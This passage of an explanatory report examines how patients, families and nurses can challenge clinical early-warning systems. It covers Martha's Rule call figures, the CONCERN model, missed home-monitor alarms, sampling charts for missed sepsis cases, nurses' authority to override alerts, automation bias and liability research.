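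The caller rings the hospital's own number, which may be on a poster or the hospital's website. There is no national number. NHS England restricted the first phase to hospitals that already had a critical care outreach team on duty day and night (*Implementation of first phase of Martha's Rule*). These teams bring intensive care skills to patients on ordinary wards.

NHS England's *Martha's Rule: core standards* requires the reviewer to be a clinician who is not directly responsible for the patient's continuing care and who has the skills to assess deterioration, but it does not require a particular team. That clinician either examines the patient or gets the right person to do so, and must clearly communicate the outcome to whoever raised the concern. Martha's Rule comes close to contestation as defined here because a call obliges somebody outside the patient's team to respond, although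 it does not oblige anyone to change the model or its threshold.

The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper points out in *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) that callers cannot insist on a particular test or treatment, and do not have to diagnose the problem or prove that anything is wrong. It advises them to explain what has changed, when it began, whom they have told and why they are still worried. In the invented case of the woman recovering from bowel surgery, her daughter could say, without mentioning the score, "She was clear-headed at six and now she doesn't know where she is. I told the nurse at ten and nobody has examined her."

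The NHS Standard Contract requires hospital trusts to implement all three components by 31 March 2027. NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es* (2026) gives March 2028 as the date for emergency departments, maternity units and neonatal units. Some hospitals still offer the rule only on certain wards, so a relative should ask about it early in the stay. NHS England is testing it in a few mental health settings and community hospitals, but most psychiatric patients and people monitored at home do not have it yet.

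Other countries have similar schemes. Under Ryan's Rule, in the Australian state of Queensland, relatives ring one number for the whole state, which is easier to publicise than a different number for each hospital. Goodlede's *Martha's Rule rolled out at every A&E department in England*, which summarises a BBC report, says that Scotland has begun using Martha's Rule, Wales has a similar scheme called Call4Concern, and Northern Ireland is considering one.

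### What the calls have found

People made 19,177 calls between September 2024 and July 2026. According to NHS England figures reported by Penningtons Manches Cooper, 5,660 of these calls (30%) concerned acute deterioration. Of those, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 to another change in treatment, so about 18% of all calls changed a deteriorating patient's care.

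NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) has the most detailed figures, which run to March 2026.

| Caller | Calls | Concerned acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Staff calls were about twice as likely as family calls to concern deterioration. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports almost the same result for an earlier period, in which there were 12,301 calls in total and 61% of the 1,781 staff calls identified deterioration. Staff can see the patient's chart and have probably tried the ordinary channels first. But families made five times as many calls, so they still alerted reviewers to more than twice as many deteriorating patients. A hospital that restricted the helpline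 to staff to avoid unnecessary calls would have missed most of these cases.

Of the 9,145 calls that did not concern acute deterioration, 3,340 concerned other clinical problems, such as a delayed investigation or a medication problem, and 3,360 concerned communication or discharge planning. Such calls could be useful even when the patient was not acutely deteriorating, whereas a false sepsis alert rarely reveals a missed dose of medicine.

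Reviewers also receive a manageable number of calls. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites reported 1,180 calls, an average of between five and six each. English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month, so fewer than one admission in 1,200 led to a call, though not every ward was taking part. The low number could mean that many people who should call do not.

The share of calls that concern deterioration seems to be falling, but the fall may not mean much, because NHS England's *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing one edition of the data with another. NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha's Rule in first 16 months* (2026) put the share at 34% of 10,119 calls up to December 2025, with 446 transfers to enhanced care. By July 2026 the share was 30%. More hospitals had joined by then, and people may have been calling about a wider range of problems.

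NHS England says early evidence suggests that the rule is saving lives. This is plausible, but the figures have no comparison group. Even without a call, some of the 749 patients would have moved to intensive care an hour later, and for some that hour may have mattered a great deal. NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations' *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* describes a large study now under way and leaves open whether the rule reduces deterioration across all groups.

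### What the early warning score was before the call

Since June 2025, hospitals have also recorded whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered a review without the call. By March 2026 they had recorded this for 2,255 of the 2,386 deterioration calls in that period.

| Outcome of the call | Score would have triggered a review | Score would not have triggered a review |
|---|---|---|
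| Transfer of care | 90 (21%) | 254 (14%) |
| Other change in treatment | 270 (62%) | 994 (55%) |
| Advice only | 79 (18%) | 568 (31%) |
| Total | 439 | 1,816 |

In 81% of these calls, the patient's score had been too low to trigger a review, but more than two-thirds of those patients needed a change in care. For the period to May 2026, the share of calls with a score too low to trigger a review was 82%. Patients with scores above the trigger were more likely to be transferred, but nearly three-quarters of the transfers were for patients with scores below it.

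The NHS figures show that the calls find ill patients whom the early warning score did not catch, but they cannot show how many such patients there are. The score could miss far fewer than 81% of deteriorating patients, because people call when nobody is responding, and staff usually respond to a high score. Suppose that 1,000 patients deteriorate and the score catches 900 of them. Staff see almost all of the 900, so only five of their families call. The families of 20 of the other 100 patients also call. The score would then have been too low in 20 of the 25 calls, or 80%, although it missed only 10% of the patients.

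Most of the patients with low scores seem to have been ill in ways that their vital signs did not yet show, and more frequent measurement alone would not have helped them. If old measurements had been the main cause of the low scores, taking new ones at the review should have pushed many scores over the trigger. But where hospitals recorded a score at the time of the review, 77% were still too low, compared with 81% beforehand. The two sets of patients are not identical, and NHS England warns against using the data for statistical comparison of escalation tools.

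In the 439 calls with a score above the trigger, somebody still had to ring for help. Lowering the threshold would not help these patients, because the failure came after the scoring, in the notification or the response.

None of this describes machine learning models directly. NEWS is a simple sum that a nurse could work out on paper, while a monitoring model may use hundreds of inputs and may catch some patients whom NEWS misses. The national data do not record whether a hospital used such a model or what its score was. A hospital that has one could record this itself fairly easily, by storing the model's latest score and threshold whenever someone calls.

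### Who does not call

People can't use a telephone number they have never heard of. *Martha's Rule in Action* (NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, 2026) announces an interim evaluation that combined case studies at three trusts with a public survey and a review of existing evidence. NHS England reports that only 32% of the 2,047 people surveyed in September 2025 knew of Martha's Rule, and 83% of those had heard of it through the news. People with higher education were four times as likely to know of it, and awareness was 40% higher in upper income groups.

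Patients from poor areas were nonetheless overrepresented in the calls. Those from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of deterioration calls but 21.3% of hospital episodes, compared with 14.5% of calls and 18.2% of episodes for the least deprived fifth. Posters and ward staff may reach people whom the newspapers don't, and some of these calls came from staff. Poorer patients may also be sicker on average and so need more calls, in which case 25.8% could still be too low. Hospitals collect these details only for deterioration calls, so the figures can't show whether poorer families also ring about other problems.

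There is less evidence on ethnicity and language. White patients accounted for a slightly larger share of deterioration calls than of hospital episodes (85.0% against 83.7%), and patients in the "other ethnic groups" category for a smaller share (2.0% against 2.9%). Black patients' share of calls was also smaller (3.2% against 3.8%), but this difference could be due to chance. About 4% of deterioration calls concerned patients whose recorded language was not English, but NHS England has no matching figure for all inpatients, so it is not known whether this is low. The interim evaluation did identify language as a barrier, along with isolation, older age, cognitive impairment, disability and poor literacy.

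Many patients are too ill to call. Patients made only 14% of the calls, and their calls were less likely than anyone else's to concern acute deterioration. This is probably because patients who are well enough to find the poster and dial the number are often not the ones in most danger. A confused or sedated patient needs someone else to notice, and a patient with no visitors at night may have only the nurse to do so. None of the 323 deterioration calls about patients aged 18 or under came from the patients themselves.

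The daily question in the first component matters most for these people, because they don't have to speak up first. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had asked it in 78% of the cases that led to a deterioration call. In 448 cases the answer was the reason for the call, and 359 of these calls (80%) led to a transfer or another change in treatment. The core standards allow a relative to help a patient with dementia or a learning disability to answer, and a member of staff to speak for a patient who has nobody.

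Fear of being thought difficult probably deters some callers too, but the evidence is indirect because the national data leave out people who considered calling and decided against it. More than a thousand staff have used the helplines, and Martha's parents take this as evidence that hierarchy and "some doctors' resistance to being challenged" affect hospital care every day. If trained nurses need a separate number to get a colleague to look at a patient, relatives can hardly find it easier. A hospital could learn more by asking families at discharge whether they had ever wanted to call and what stopped them.

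The response also affects whether people call again. The interim evaluation found that patients and relatives felt the rule helped them be heard, but that hospitals needed to explain more clearly what staff had done after a call. A daughter who calls at ten and has heard nothing by midnight may conclude that the reviewer agreed with the ward, even if the reviewer has ordered a scan.

### A nurse's worry as evidence

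When a sensor is wrong, a nurse's concern may be the only sign of it. Gleason, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Does nurse use of a standardized flowsheet to document communication*, tested this with occult hypoxaemia, where the oximeter reading looks normal and gives no reason for an alert. They measured concern using a standard form on which nurses record contacting a physician or another senior clinician. Nurses voiced concern 46% more often before confirmed occult hypoxaemia.

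The 46% is a relative increase, not the share of worried nurses who were right. If nurses voiced concern about 10 in every 100 patients with accurate readings, they would have done so for about 15 in every 100 with occult hypoxaemia, and said nothing about the other 85. A nurse's concern is therefore a reason to check the oxygen by another method, but a lack of concern is weak evidence that the reading is right. Confirming occult hypoxaemia requires a blood sample, which staff take mainly from patients they already think may be ill, so the study provides little evidence about patients whom nobody tested.

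The CONCERN early warning system, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), builds this kind of evidence into its model. According to Patient Safety Solutions, it uses metadata about nurses' checks, such as the date, time and type of each entry. The reasoning, according to CU Anschutz's *nurses power ai model to improve care of hospitalized patients*, is that when nurses are concerned about a patient, "they change how they measure the patient".

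Suppose a ward normally takes vital signs at midnight and 4 a.m. A nurse who is worried by how a patient looks goes back at 1, 2 and 2:30, and adds a comment each time. Every measurement is normal, so a model that uses only the values keeps the score low. CONCERN can raise the score because the nurse has made three unscheduled visits. The physician then sees a warning based on the nurse's judgement, even if the nurse has not yet felt able to ring about a patient with normal vital signs.

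*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2024) reports a cluster-randomised trial of CONCERN. The trial assigned whole hospital units, rather than individual patients, to use the system or continue as usual. It included 74 units, according to UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. It lasted a year and covered more than 60,000 patients, according to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The risk of death was over 35% lower with CONCERN, the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, and the average stay was more than half a day shorter.

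These are strong results, and randomisation makes them much better evidence than the before-and-after study of automatic team activation in New Jersey. However, the reductions are relative. If 20 in 1,000 patients would otherwise die, a 35% reduction saves seven of them. CU Anschutz also reports a 12% increase in the number of patients who left hospital alive. As simple proportions, the two results would be consistent only if about a quarter of patients had died under usual care. That is unlikely, so the 12% probably reflects how soon patients went home. CONCERN's claimed 42-hour lead in detecting deterioration is an upper limit, measured against models that use only physiological data.

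Patients on CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care at any given point in their stay (hazard ratio 1.25). Hospitals usually count such transfers as failures, but because deaths fell here, the increase more likely shows that staff moved ill patients sooner. Gleason herself asks in the interview whether a given rescue "was ever going to be needed", which nobody can answer for an individual patient.

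CONCERN could also fail to flag patients whom nurses are worried about. A nurse with too many patients one night may be worried about three of them but have no time for extra checks on any. The model would then receive the same pattern of entries as from a quiet ward. The same could happen if a hospital replaced nurses' measurements with sensors that record every minute, whether or not anyone is worried. A relative's worry reaches the model only if a nurse acts on it. Nurses on wards with such a system therefore still need to be able to phone for help, and should know that a low score may mean only that they have been too busy to write anything down.

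### When the patient is at home

At home, the patient may be the only person who can notice that an alert hasn't come, and the alert often depends on a phone that the hospital doesn't control. In February 2025 the FDA warned people with diabetes about missed alerts from continuous glucose monitors, insulin pumps and other devices that use smartphone apps. A glucose monitor has a small sensor under the skin and sends readings to the phone, which should sound an alarm when glucose is dangerously high or low. The FDA had received reports from users who thought their alarms were on, but the alarms didn't sound or the users didn't hear them. It said missed alarms may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths.

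The causes were often ordinary phone settings. A "do not disturb" mode can suppress an alarm, an operating system update can change the permissions the app needs, and new earphones can send the sound away from the speaker. In each case, the sensor and the reading are fine. The FDA advised users to check their alert settings regularly, particularly after an update or connecting a new device.

A user who feels unwell can quickly tell the possible causes apart. Suppose a man with diabetes wakes at three in the morning, sweating and shaky. His phone has made no sound, so he opens the app.

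- If it shows 3.1 mmol/L, which is low, the sensor worked and the alarm failed. He should treat the low glucose first and look at the settings afterwards.
- If it shows no recent reading, the sensor has lost its connection, and he needs a finger-prick test.
- If it shows 6.2, a normal value, his symptoms and the reading disagree, and he also needs a finger-prick test.

When symptoms and readings disagree, the standard advice is to take a second measurement. It should use a different method, since a faulty sensor may repeat its error. A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags some minutes behind the blood, so a reading can look normal while blood glucose is falling fast. A finger-prick test measures the blood itself. If it shows 3.0 mmol/L, the patient can act without anyone's permission, which makes a missing low-glucose alarm the easiest silence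 to challenge in health monitoring.

Patients with a home pulse oximeter can't take blood from an artery to check its reading. Trying another finger or warming a cold hand may correct a poor reading, but not a bias that affects everyone with their skin colour. Somebody who is increasingly breathless should call for help even if the oximeter reads 95%.

If a remote team receives the readings, the patient should ask when the last one arrived. A lack of alerts doesn't show that the patient is well if the transmitter has stopped working. A home-care provider can catch such failures by telephoning when a reading is missing, at least for patients who live alone.

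### Looking for missed patients in the records

All of these routes depend on someone suspecting that something is wrong. When nobody does, the hospital can find the silence only by reviewing its records afterwards.

The obvious method is to read a random sample of charts from patients who had no alert, but it takes a lot of work. The TREWS figures show how much. The system screened 469,419 encounters and flagged 31,591, which leaves 437,828 without an alert. Of the 9,805 septic encounters, 1,772 were in this group. The chance *p* that a randomly chosen chart belongs to a missed septic patient is therefore

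*p* = 1,772 / 437,828 ≈ 0.00405, or one in 247.

The chance of finding no such patient in *n* charts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, so

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 740.

If each chart takes 20 minutes, reading 740 charts would take about 247 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work, and would find three missed patients on average. At TREWS's miss rate, a hospital that reads only 100 charts would find no missed patients two times out of three, so it learns very little from finding none.

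The true yield could be somewhat better, because the 1,772 may not include patients whom both the model and the clinicians missed. A physician who reads the whole chart might recognise some of these patients, for whom the silence mattered most.

The hospital can read fewer charts by starting with patients who had an event that suggests something went wrong, such as an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3,000 of the encounters without an alert ended in such a transfer and 300 of these patients had sepsis. One in ten of these charts would then reveal a missed patient, and reading 29 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading 740 of them would reveal about 74 missed patients, compared with three in 740 random charts.

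But by reviewing transfers, the hospital could find at most 300 of the 1,772. The other 1,472 include patients who died on the ward, recovered after late treatment, or went home and fell ill again. The hospital also cannot learn from these reviews how often the model misses patients overall, because it has chosen charts in which something had already gone badly. The number of transfers can also mislead. In the CONCERN trial, transfers rose while deaths fell, so a hospital that judged its model by transfers alone might have switched off a system that was helping.

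| Charts to review | Main advantage | Patients it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample without an alert | Gives an estimate of the overall miss rate | Few by design, but most samples are too small to find many |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | Finds serious cases quickly | Those who died on the ward or recovered without a transfer |
| Escalation calls with a low score | Includes a timed record of what somebody noticed | Those for whom nobody called |
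| Discharge diagnoses of sepsis | Easy to search for | Those whom nobody diagnosed |

Escalation calls are probably the most neglected of these. In ten months, English hospitals recorded 1,816 deterioration calls in which the early warning score would not have triggered a review, and 1,248 of those calls led to a change in care. A hospital with a monitoring model could look up the model's score for every such patient. The hospital would already know what the caller noticed and when, which a reviewer can rarely reconstruct from a chart picked at random.

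A hospital should read all the charts from transfers and calls, plus a modest random sample of other charts each month. It could draw more of the sample from patients who scored near the threshold or had no score, since missed cases are probably more common among them. It would then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If it samples a tenth of near-threshold charts and a thousandth of the others, each missed patient in the first group counts as 10 and each in the second as 1,000. One missed patient with a low score would therefore add 1,000 to the estimate, so the hospital should combine several months of results before relying on the total.

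For each missed patient, the reviewer checks the log to see whether the score was low, data were missing, or the notification failed, and then asks whether an alert would have made any difference. If the patient arrived with obvious sepsis and had antibiotics within the hour, the missing alert did no harm. If the first antibiotic came nine hours after the patient's daughter told a nurse that her mother was confused, an alert might have helped, but so might the nurse acting on the daughter's report.

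## Protecting staff who disagree with the system

Nurses who call for help despite a low score, or withhold treatment despite an alert, may expect to get into trouble even when the rules allow them to disagree with the system. Most of the evidence comes from nurses in the United States, much of it through one union, so it is more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

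### Refusing what an alert calls for

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, but she was sure the model had not allowed for his leukaemia. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes her account. She said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after such an alert, that she needed a physician's approval to override it, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although she thought this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

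UC Davis described its rules differently, telling the Journal that it recommends these protocols but does not require them, and that a nurse with strong doubts should use her judgement and contact the physician. It said it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

Both accounts could be accurate. A protocol that managers call a recommendation may feel like an order to nurses, especially if they have never seen a colleague decline it. The exception is also hard to apply because hospitals usually intend a sepsis protocol to represent the standard of care, so a nurse who departs from it can't be sure in advance whether the exception applies.

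Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, refused to give a patient intravenous fluids after a sepsis alert. The alert appeared while he was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told him to start the fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, and warned that her kidneys could not cope with so much fluid, which might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital, St. Rose Dominican, said it could not comment on a specific case and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

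Hart objected to one step of the protocol, and he could have been right about the fluids even if the woman had sepsis. He was also lucky that a physician was within earshot. On a general ward at night, the charge nurse's instruction might have been final.

Each case rests on the nurse's own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the Scientific American article as the only report of Hart's case. It uses the article's publication date as the incident date because Hart said only that the event happened "a few years" earlier. Beebe is a representative of the California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United (NNU), the largest American nurses' union.

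NNU has also surveyed nurses about their authority to override AI. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 24% of 1,042 registered nurses said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these, 17% (about 43 nurses) said they could override the algorithm, 34% (about 85) needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% (about 78) were not allowed to override it. The question covered staffing as well as patient care, so some of the 78 may not have been thinking of clinical alerts.

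National Nurses United received more than 2,300 responses to a larger survey in early 2024. It reports that 40% of nurses in hospitals that use scores to predict a patient's outcome or complications could not modify those scores. A hospital has a good reason to forbid edits, because an edited score no longer shows what the model calculated. Nurses lose little from such a ban if they can correct the inputs and act against the score. The figure is more worrying if these nurses also had to follow whatever protocol the score triggered.

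### Having to answer every alert

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests and monitors its tools and that they support clinicians, who still make the decisions.

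If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are much more precise than those of the Epic sepsis model in the study by Wong and colleagues. His complaint shows that even fairly precise alerts can be a burden if there are enough of them. A nurse who answers eight alerts in a shift, at ten minutes each (invented figures), spends 80 minutes on them, half of that on patients who did not need her.

The policy is meant to keep nurses from missing an important alert, but having to close every alert leaves them less time to work out whether each one is wrong. A nurse can comply quickly by starting the protocol without thinking about it, or by dismissing the alert without visiting the patient. Alarm fatigue makes such dismissals more likely. Vague alerts add to the problem. Beebe says that the BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis piloted but did not adopt, reported changes in vital signs without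 giving specifics, and that she often followed up alarms and found no problem.

Cuffari (2026), in *US Nursing Strikes Highlight Systemic Challenges*, reports that some organisations require nurses to cross-check AI-generated alerts manually before treating the patient. She considers this necessary, but points out that it adds to nurses' duties when the technology was supposed to reduce them.

A hospital with such a policy should measure how much staff time it takes and provide enough staff to cover it. It could also accept a short answer where that is safe. For example, if a nurse examined the patient 15 minutes before the alert and nothing has changed, she should be able to record that and move on.

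### When alert data become performance data

A model that logs each alert and the response to it also records what each nurse did. In August 2026, Black Book Research, a market-research firm, polled 202 nurses about AI in their hospitals. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, 65% felt watched or tracked by at least one AI system, and 51% said their employers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 33% were less willing to report a near miss, an error that could have harmed a patient but didn't.

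Other answers suggest how this pressure discourages disagreement. Among the nurses, 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, which they could avoid by following the alert, and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context. Another finding was that 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts, which is worse than open disagreement because nobody can review an unrecorded workaround.

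About half (52%) also said they had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags. This could affect models such as CONCERN, which infers nurses' worry about a patient partly from when they make entries. If nurses time their entries to avoid flags, CONCERN's scores will partly reflect their worry about managers.

These percentages are rough. Even if the 202 nurses were a random sample, the 95% interval around the 38% would run from about 31% to 45%. TechTarget does not report how Black Book recruited them, and nurses who dislike AI may have been more likely to answer. The other 62% did not necessarily feel unsafe, since some may have had no opinion or nothing to override. The nurses also described only how willing they were to report near misses, so their answers don't show whether reports actually fell. A hospital could check its own records to see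 whether reports fell after it installed a model.

Nurses outside hospital wards have reported similar pressure. Seven current and former Kaiser advice-line nurses told the news site The Markup that managers routinely criticised those who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time counted towards monthly performance scores. *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026) also reports that AI systems have rated the nurses' empathy and tone of voice. These nurses answer calls rather than monitoring alerts, but their account shows how records of patient care can also be used to assess staff.

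### How much weight the nurses' reports can bear

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) is a study of nurses published in November 2026 by the AI Now Institute, an American policy research centre critical of the AI industry. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for the tools' errors. They also argue that technical benchmarks are too narrow a test, because a tool can change who holds power at work.

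El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes evidence from eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, all of them NNU members. One nurse in Nevada said his hospital had replaced the sitters who watched individual patients at risk of falling with a remote worker who watched patients in five facilities. He believed the worker was in Oregon, but did not know how many patients that person was watching. A nurse who disagrees with a remote observer like this may not know whom to call.

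Wells and Park accept that they can't tell how common such experiences are. HCA Healthcare, a hospital company whose scheduling software the report discusses, objected that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effect. That objection is fair if the interviews are used as a survey, but the accounts of 16 nurses are enough to show that a problem exists somewhere.

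| Evidence | Participants | Position of the body behind it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union survey reported in 2023 | 1,042 registered nurses | Critical of how hospitals use AI | Mixes patient care with staffing |
| Union survey, early 2024 | Over 2,300 nurses | Wanted an immediate pause on AI in health care | Respondents may be the most dissatisfied |
| Black Book survey, August 2026 | 202 nurses | Market-research firm | Small sample, recruitment unclear |
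| AI Now report, November 2026 | 16 in focus groups, about 60 in a workshop | Critical of AI companies | All participants from one union |

NNU's position is more moderate than its call for a pause suggests. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the union accepts AI could help its members, but has been far more outspoken against its use so far than most American unions. NNU would rather have hospitals hire more nurses, so it has a reason to publicise the failures of software that might replace them, while hospitals have a reason to deny those failures.

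The sources are also not fully independent. Wells and Park support their point about responsibility with NNU's 2024 survey and the Scientific American article about Beebe and Hart. Beebe also appears in the Wall Street Journal report. The agreement between the surveys is still some evidence, especially since Black Book is not a union, but it is weaker than four separate investigations would be.

Nurses and their employers also repeatedly disagree about what the rules allow. Beebe said she had to follow the protocol, and UC Davis said she didn't have to. A psychiatric nurse told AI Now that nobody at his facility could change the schedules HCA's software produced, and HCA said nurse leaders could. A hospital can investigate this cheaply by anonymously asking staff who may override each system and what would happen to someone who did. If half the nurses give an answer that differs from the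 policy, the hospital has found an obstacle to overriding the system, regardless of who is right about the policy.

### Following the system against other evidence

Some staff leave alerts unchallenged because they have stopped trusting their own observations. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Michigan and was a vice-president of National Nurses United by 2024, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over what they see. Other clinicians warned that penalties for overriding alerts would make this worse.

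Experiments with clinicians show that automation bias can be substantial. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge the causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A deliberately biased model, for instance one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points. When highlighted areas on the X-ray were added to explain the biased model's diagnosis, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, so the explanations did little to help clinicians notice that the model was wrong.

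Training may not be enough either. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with training in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice throughout. Part of this gap may reflect the lack of good advice in those three cases and not a tendency to follow bad advice. The earlier experiment avoids this problem because it also measured the clinicians without AI.

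Neither experiment involved monitoring alerts, bedside nurses or a patient anyone could examine. A clinician at the bedside has evidence that a written case lacks, which should make a wrong alert easier to recognise, but she also has less time and more to lose by disagreeing. The experiments don't show the combined effect of these differences, or how much staff rely on the absence of an alert.

A hospital could reduce automation bias by asking the nurse to record her own impression of the patient before the screen shows the score. This would take a few seconds on routine rounds. It can't work for an alert, because she receives the model's output before she has seen the patient.

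### Why a recorded disagreement can look worse after harm

Suppose a nurse records that she has examined a patient and thinks his sepsis alert is wrong. Nobody will read the entry if he is well in the morning, but if he has sepsis, his record will show the warning, the time, and her name beside the decision to reject it. A colleague who follows an equally doubtful alert can point to the protocol if the treatment does harm. A nurse who is right about 95 of every 100 alerts she dismisses will still be wrong about five, and a lawyer or disciplinary panel will see only those entries.

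*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes how British clinicians think about this risk. Experienced clinicians in diabetes care and obstetrics held mock consultations with actors, using different versions of a simulated decision tool. The researchers then interviewed the clinicians, and a separate group of clinicians judged from the transcripts whether their decisions were appropriate. Clinicians and patient representatives agreed that the clinician would be liable if the patient came to harm. One doctor was not willing to "put my GMC registration on the line" for the tool's statistics. Doctors need this registration to practise medicine in the UK.

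Lawton and colleagues argue that a clinician who rejects a recommendation will have to justify doing so if something goes wrong, because lawyers would obviously ask about it in cross-examination. So she may accept advice that she thinks is second-best but defensible. This differs from automation bias, because she knows that she disagrees. They also warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks", who take the blame for faults in software they didn't design, since British product liability law is hard to apply to AI. The research was funded by the MPS Foundation, which the Medical Protection Society set up. The society defends doctors against negligence claims, so it has an interest in moving liability away from them, although the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

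Experiments with potential jurors suggest that the clinicians' fear is reasonable. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues told more than 1,300 American adults about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI system did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
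|---|---|---|
| Found the abnormality, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |

On a ward, the first row resembles dismissing a true alert, and the second resembles missing a patient the model did not flag. The radiologist made the same mistake in both, but participants blamed the radiologist far more for it after a disagreement with the AI. When the AI also missed the problem, the radiologist received about as much blame as when there was no AI, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the brain-bleed case, participants were more lenient towards the radiologist who disagreed if they were told how often the system raised false alarms. A hospital that records the system's local precision would therefore help staff defend a dismissal later.

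*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a similar experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a physician's choice of drug dose after it had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the physician more favourably for rejecting the advice and providing standard care. An alert that triggers an established sepsis protocol resembles the first case, because a nurse who declines to follow it seems to be going against both the software and accepted practice.

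These participants read a short account alone. A real jury would hear experts and deliberate, and might learn why the physician disagreed. Neither experiment tested whether recording a good reason at the time would have changed the verdict. Recording a reason probably helps, because a specific one is evidence of careful work. Nurses may also worry less about a jury than about their employer and licensing board, which these studies did not examine.

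### A rule that a reasoned override is not misconduct

A hospital can choose which staff it disciplines, even though it can't control how a court will judge them. A suitable disciplinary rule might read as follows.

> Staff do not commit misconduct by departing from an alert or its protocol if they examine the patient, record a reason and tell the responsible clinician. This applies even if the patient later proves to have the condition it flagged.

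Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish between a decision that matches the patient's true condition and one that the available evidence justified. A disciplinary panel should judge whether the evidence justified the decision. Otherwise, a nurse who reasonably dismisses many alerts will eventually be wrong about one and could lose her job for it.

The rule should still allow discipline for a nurse who dismisses alerts without looking at the patient. It should not excuse staff who follow an alert despite plain evidence that the treatment will harm the patient. If staff had to give a reason only when they overrode an alert, they would still be safer agreeing with the system.

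UC Davis's statement to the Wall Street Journal comes close to such a rule, but Beebe evidently did not feel it protected her. A written version, with two or three examples from the hospital's own wards, would be more convincing than a statement to a newspaper. Lawton and colleagues likewise recommend that health organisations tell clinicians explicitly what to do when they disagree with an AI tool, and that nobody treat the tool as a senior colleague. HIT Consultant reports that the American Nurses Association held a national meeting on AI in April 2026. In the resulting report, the association lists unclear liability among the risks and calls for guardrails led by nurses.

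### A second clinician to call

Beebe said she needed a physician's approval, while Hart was helped by a physician who happened to be nearby. A second clinician protects a nurse who can reach one quickly, but waiting for one obstructs her if she must carry out the disputed step in the meantime.

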